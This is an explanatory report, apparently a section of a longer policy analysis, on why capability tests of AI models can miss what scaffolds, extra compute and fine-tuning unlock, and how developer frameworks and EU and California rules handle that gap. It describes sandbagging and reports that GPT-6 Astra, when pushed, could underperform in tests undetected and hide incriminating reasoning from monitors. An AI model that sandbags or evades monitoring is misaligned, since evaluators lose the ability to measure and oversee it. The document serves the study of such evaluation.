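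The next step was to combine the gains. Within each kind of enhancement, Lifland and colleagues multiplied the existing total by the new gain raised to a power between 0 and 1. Their total for tools was already 9 when they added Toolformer, with a gain of 7. They guessed a power of 0.3 because Toolformer overlaps with earlier tools, and 9 × 7^0.3 gives a new total of 16. They combined the five kinds in a similar way. With the totals sorted from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, the overall gain is

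C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

The gains multiply in full when M is 1, and only the largest counts when M is 0. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by weighing general considerations and checking a few combinations against their intuition. The table shows the results for other values they considered defensible. The last column applies their formula to their final totals for the five kinds, which cover enhancements up to late 2023.

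| Value of M | Growth per year (powers of ten) | Growth per year (factor) | Overall gain by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 | 46,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 | 2.4 million |

After two years, the lowest growth rate would be equivalent to about 16 times the training compute and the highest to about 1,600 times. That difference comes entirely from a guess about how well enhancements combine, because there was hardly any data on this. In one of the few measured cases, two agent designs had gains of about 4 times and 400 times on a set of questions that require several steps of research. Together they gave a gain of about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of the two. This supports choosing a higher M, but Lifland and colleagues note that scaffolds may help more than usual on these questions.

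Later enhancements often use more computing, so some of the apparent growth in the forecast comes from the extra computing rather than better methods. The list also leaves out enhancements whose gains nobody had measured, which pushes the forecast too low. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel, but did not test this. They also expected returns to diminish for any one model, since no amount of software would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. The data can't show this effect because researchers move on to newer models.

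Lifland and colleagues did not want readers to take their central estimate too seriously, and published it as preparation for experiments. They recommended that future work mostly measure performance on dangerous tasks directly instead of converting it into compute. Their list of enhancements is also out of date because it includes step-by-step reasoning, which developers now train into their models. Applying the forecast's growth rates to a current model would therefore count some gains twice. The forecast's most useful result is that evaluators need experiments that hold the model fixed and add enhancements both one at a time and together.

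### Testers who stand in for attackers

Redwood Research describes a way to set an upper limit on what attackers could do with a model without knowing the most the model could ever do. The evaluator tests the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as capable as the people who might misuse it. If the team can't use the model to cause the harm in question, those people probably can't either. This requires comparing the team's labour and skill with theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger than the combined pool of lone terrorists it represents, and its members are probably more skilled.

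Better access to the model can also make up for having fewer attempts. Testers with no advantage over a user need more than 430 failures in a row to be confident that the user's hundred attempts will probably all fail. If the testers are ten times as likely as the user to succeed on each attempt, 42 failures are enough.

However, this estimate depends on getting the size of the testers' advantage right. If the testers are only twice as likely as the user to succeed on each attempt, 42 failures are compatible with a 97% chance that at least one of the user's hundred attempts works. An evaluator could measure the advantage by giving a second team only the access that attackers will have and comparing the two teams' results. Password-locked models, which METR suggests for checking an evaluation procedure, would allow the same comparison on a skill the researchers know the model has.

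Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests can't set an upper bound is about everything a model could do under any conditions. A bounding adversary gives a narrower bound, on what a particular group could do with current methods. For misuse by individuals or small groups, this is enough to decide whether to release a model, provided that the testers have a real advantage over these groups and the developer can react when methods improve. Better public scaffolds don't necessarily remove that advantage, because the testers can use them too.

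The approach is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Redwood distinguishes between bounding what people can do with a model and bounding what the model might do in new situations during use. Training a model to be helpful on every request should remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because that reluctance will show up during training, but it may not remove sandbagging on a few important tasks.

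Holding back test tasks can make this problem worse. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on the first five and tests it on the rest. One test task is to cooperate secretly with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. The model may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging on this task alone. If it is sandbagging, training on the first five tasks might not have helped, just as answers from other tests did not help in the auditing game.

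Training a model on human examples can fail to bring out its full ability, even if the model is not hiding anything. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that finds its own method.

Testing with a bounding adversary fails most clearly when a model's weights are openly released. The testers may be stronger than any attacker on the day of release, but attackers can keep the weights and use fine-tuning methods and scaffolds that appear years later. Redwood doubts that a developer could produce a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss has the same weakness.

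### Testing again after release

For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Redwood suggests treating its time in use as a series of short periods. In each period, the developer assumes attackers' methods stay roughly constant and tests against a conservative version of them. When scaffolds or training methods improve, the developer runs the tests again. The pre-release estimate then has to hold only until the next test.

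The interval between tests should depend on the margin. If the threshold is a time horizon twice as long as the measured one, and better software lengthens the model's horizon by 10% a month, the margin will be gone after about seven months. A developer that needs two months to run new tests and strengthen its safeguards would have to start within five. The 10% is an assumption, but developers could measure the actual rate by retesting the same model with each new scaffold. The results would also provide the record needed to set future margins with METR's method.

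A fixed schedule is not enough, because one new harness can improve a model more in a day than months of gradual progress. Testers can only copy methods they know about, and a skilled attacker may keep a scaffold secret, so the developer also has to watch how people use the model. A serious misuse that testers had judged out of the model's reach would be direct evidence that the margin was too small.

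METR's protocol recommends that when a model reaches a level of concern, the developer should often pause and build more thorough tests before taking expensive precautions. But a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce a lower score, so METR wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the tests and their results.

Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that hosts its model can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. After an open release, testers can only use new results to warn governments and possible victims about what the model can now do.

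## How safety frameworks and public rules treat the uncertainty

Developers mostly decide how to handle this uncertainty themselves, under their own rules and, increasingly, under the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards for a model that crosses one. All three accept that a test can miss part of what a model can do. They differ on how capable the testers must be, how much margin to leave for what they miss, when to test again, and what to do when results are unclear.

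### Whose abilities the testers have to match

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI wants its tests to come close to the full capability that the attackers it worries about could get from the model. It therefore tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune the model for these tests, as it did with gpt-oss four months later.

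This standard covers only the scaffolds that OpenAI knows about on the day of the test. The blogger ailabwatch, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the first version promised tests on models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The blogger claims that OpenAI ignored this promise.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers try to give the model scaffolds and other additions like those in the systems people will probably build with it. This is a good standard for ordinary use, but it could miss additions that only an attacker would bother to build.

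Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the attackers in its thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, they are a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities. Testers can use these descriptions to work out what such a team could afford. A hacking team with $1 million, for example, could make 100,000 attempts at $10 each, the average AISI paid for a long attempt. A tester with no other advantage would need more than 400,000 failed attempts to be confident that the team would probably fail every time. Nobody could run that many for every task, so testers also need better access to the model than the attackers have.

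The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 requires their tests to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the way under study. The tests must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools. The appendix lists test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as things testers can adjust. It thus combines OpenAI's standard with Google DeepMind's and covers most of the ways a test can fall short. But it sets no token budget or number of attempts, so developers still have to judge how capable the attackers are.

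The same appendix requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research category, meaning a capability it studies but has not tied to a firm threshold. Its "potential response" is to find a way to elicit the hidden ability or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's score without sandbagging. OpenAI's framework gives no method for calculating that bound.

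Both responses also depend on someone suspecting that the model is sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The researchers had mostly told Astra to hide what it was doing, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, but it doesn't show that Astra does. But reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice sandbagging, and it has become less reliable.

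### Margins below the threshold

Even a tester who matches today's attackers has to allow for better methods later. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments. ailabwatch objects that a lower bound is not enough, because the tests are meant to find how dangerous the model could be at most. OpenAI's framework does not mention a safety margin.

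Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so the buffer could shrink to a factor of 1.5 (6/4) just before the next test. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so one good scaffold could have used up the whole buffer.

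The buffer was also hard to measure. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict buffers with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic techniques such as best-of-n selection and chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. In the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it asked for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests.

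Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but it began testing more often and brought forward its work on safeguards. The threshold leaves a margin below the dangerous level, and Google DeepMind can adjust it if progress speeds up. But the framework does not specify the size of the margin, so outsiders can't check whether it is wide enough to cover the gains from a new scaffold.

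OpenAI did adopt safety margins in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. This framework defines serious harm more broadly. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as above a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. This is a rule for doubtful cases, not a distance between a score and a threshold. It protects people only if the testers have doubts, and a model that scores low because of a bad harness may not raise any.

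The EU code also requires developers to include a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Judging past accuracy requires the kind of track record that METR lacked in 2024. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

### What leads to a new test

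Earlier frameworks used training compute and elapsed time to decide when to test next, while more recent ones rely more on reports and judgement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The table compares the rules.

| Framework | When the developer tests or reviews again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools |
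| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, and after three months of progress in fine-tuning (both as aims) |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | For new frontier models, much more capable agents, significant changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
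| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Every six months, to decide whether to update its report on a model; lighter tests may follow an update or a change in the model's risk |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | With each Risk Report, every three to six months |

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation methods. It then lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The drawback is that a model can stay in use for longer based on an old result. If better software lengthened a model's time horizon by 10% a month, the horizon would grow by a third in three months and by 77% in six.

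Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 rules are the only ones in the table that clearly require a new test when elicitation improves, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI makes a weaker commitment to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. Its main triggers are changes it makes itself, such as publishing the weights. None of these triggers clearly applies if an outside programmer builds a much better harness.

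The six-month review has a similar gap. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Whether a new harness counts as such a change depends on whether "the model" means the weights alone or the whole system. Developers can avoid this problem under the EU code, which lets them define the points at which they run lighter tests by inference compute or the tools a model has, as well as by time and training compute.

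### When a test cannot rule a capability out

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an advisory group of senior staff reviews the test results and has three main options. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. When a decision is needed before the research is finished, OpenAI's practice has been to assume the higher risk. In December 2025 it was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in hacking.

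OpenAI means some of its tests only to rule a capability out, and it notes that passing one does not show that a model has reached the threshold. For example, a model that can't exploit a flaw even when given a detailed description of it is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. A model that can do the easier task may or may not be able to do the harder one. Failing the easier test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but this still depends on good elicitation. Once models pass the easier test, it is no longer useful, and the developer has to find a harder test or classify the model without one.

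Anthropic's thresholds differ in how much proof they require. The threshold for AI systems that might sabotage human efforts applies when it is "plausible" that they could do serious, irreversible damage, so uncertainty alone is enough to trigger it. A developer then needs to make a strong argument that the systems won't do such damage. The threshold for automating AI research applies only when Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

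The second rule also depends on cost, since Anthropic counts only models that could do the work for at most five times the competitive price. A model that could replace the researchers today, but used so many tokens that it cost 20 times as much as they do, would fall below this part of the threshold. If a better harness then cut its token use by three-quarters, the same weights would reach it. The price of test-time compute can therefore determine which safeguards apply, although the model might meet the other part of the threshold, about the speed of progress, sooner.

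### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its precautionary approach to the Critical level in August 2026. After a few days of new tests on Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

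To rule this out, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra failed across many different systems and that better tools or more attempts would not have helped. A few days of testing can't show that. OpenAI instead isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

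This was less than the framework requires for a model that has reached the Critical level. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The text also says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the stricter controls. One can defend this on the grounds that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical and had specified new controls the same day. But if "cannot rule out" meant "treat as crossed", the framework would more naturally be read as requiring a full halt. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would revise the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment.

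On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new set from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this set, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer tokens, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account.

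These tests avoid several of the usual weaknesses. Using new flaws reduces the risk of leaked answers, and the experts tested real software with its defences on. OpenAI also measured Astra with the access it plans to give approved security workers, instead of the more restricted public version. Doubts about failed tests don't apply because these results are successes. The earlier precaution was correct, at least by OpenAI's own assessment.

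OpenAI released Astra two days later. The public version has extra monitoring, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. The decision to release therefore depended on how strong the safeguards were, and no longer on a claim that the model lacked the capability.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026 but handled it differently. Its AI R&D-4 threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For a model above the threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed argument about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

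Anthropic did not apply the higher classification to Opus 4.6, but it still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of the work that the higher classification would have required. The classification may not matter much for this safeguard, because the main requirement was an argument that outsiders could read. It would matter more for a safeguard that restricts what users can do, because a developer that keeps the lower classification can leave the restriction out.

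Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 relies on Risk Reports, which cover a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards together. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, according to GovAI. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July. In it, Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

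An argument can include evidence that a fixed test score leaves out, such as how the model behaves in daily use or how well the monitoring works. But a developer can always find an argument, and readers may disagree about whether it is convincing. Anthropic acknowledges this and would prefer outside bodies to judge such arguments. Its policy provides for external review of Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the company's independent trust has had the power to approve the reviewers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

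### The benefits and costs of precaution

The argument for classifying a model above a threshold when in doubt is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, it loses time and money and annoys some users, but it can remove them later. If it leaves out necessary ones, the harm may be permanent. The Preparedness Framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards that remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion loss are worth $200 million on average, even though they will almost always seem unnecessary in hindsight. The calculation is weak because nobody can measure the probability well, for the same reasons that the test was inconclusive.

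Astra shows how much computing and time precaution can take. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing, OpenAI could do about 83% as much work as before (1/1.2). It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It says that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Part of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so not all of it resulted from the classification.

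OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra may also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Restricting Astra's security skills keeps some government agencies and businesses from using them to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The delay may leave defenders worse off if attackers have other models that are nearly as good. This is a real concern because open-weight models have recently been only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, and it is an argument for giving trusted defenders early access.

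Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticizes the new version of the framework for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a developer can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this is much weaker than a duty to pause, particularly when the evidence is unclear and stopping is expensive.

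OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This limits the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but makes the level of protection depend partly on the least careful company.

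Classifying a model as dangerous also shifts the uncertainty from what it can do to how well its safeguards work. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at these rates, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10) and past Sol's over 99% of the time. With 50 attempts, the figure for Astra would also be 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, such as classifiers and account monitoring, which can stop an attacker who keeps trying. But tests of safeguards, like tests of capabilities, can understate what persistent users will achieve.

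OpenAI has continued to slow down since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. Testers can therefore learn from limited use inside the company before they have to judge what the public might do with the model.

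### Enforcement and outside comparisons

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own framework faced mainly criticism. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law doesn't specify how hard they must try to elicit a model's capabilities, so a company can comply with the law while using a weak standard, as long as it describes that standard honestly.

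Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to test matters most for the uncertainty that test-time improvements add, because a regulator otherwise sees only results from the developer's own set-up. To use this power well, the Commission's experts would need the time and access that outside testers often lack.

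Comparisons between companies also put some pressure on them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. One reviewer complained that the companies rarely explained how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. The grades are more than a year old and rely largely on what companies disclose, but they suggest that the three leading frameworks differ less from one another than those three companies differ from the other four.

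### Laws that count only training compute

Many of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, and compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning counts toward it. Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training and because it has roughly tracked capability.

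Neither figure changes when users give a model more tokens, make more attempts or build a better scaffold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. If an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some tasks, the model would perform those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. The developer would still not have the duties that come with the presumption of systemic risk, including testing the model with realistic elicitation.

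More test-time compute can do the same. MIRI's estimate that a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much computing in use can also be written as

inference compute needed ≈ (reduction in training compute)^1.4,

since 10^1.4 is about 25. A model trained with half the compute would need about 2.6 times as much in use, and one trained with a hundredth would need about 630 times as much. If an attempt with the larger model costs $10, matching it with a model trained on a tenth of the compute would cost about $250. That is a poor bargain for a company that serves millions of people, but an attacker with one valuable target could easily pay it.

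The thresholds still work reasonably well as a first filter for deciding which developers have to test their models thoroughly. The gains that MIRI measured level off, so a small model can't make up for an unlimited amount of missing training. The models that benefit most from better scaffolds and bigger budgets are usually ones that the thresholds already cover, and the price of running a small model with so much computation limits how widely people can use it this way. However, falling below a threshold is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

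The AI Act allows for some of this, because the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities, its tools or the number of its users. But the Commission first has to learn that the model has become more dangerous. For a small open-weight model with a new scaffold, the first sign may come from its users, since its developer may never have had to run the tests.
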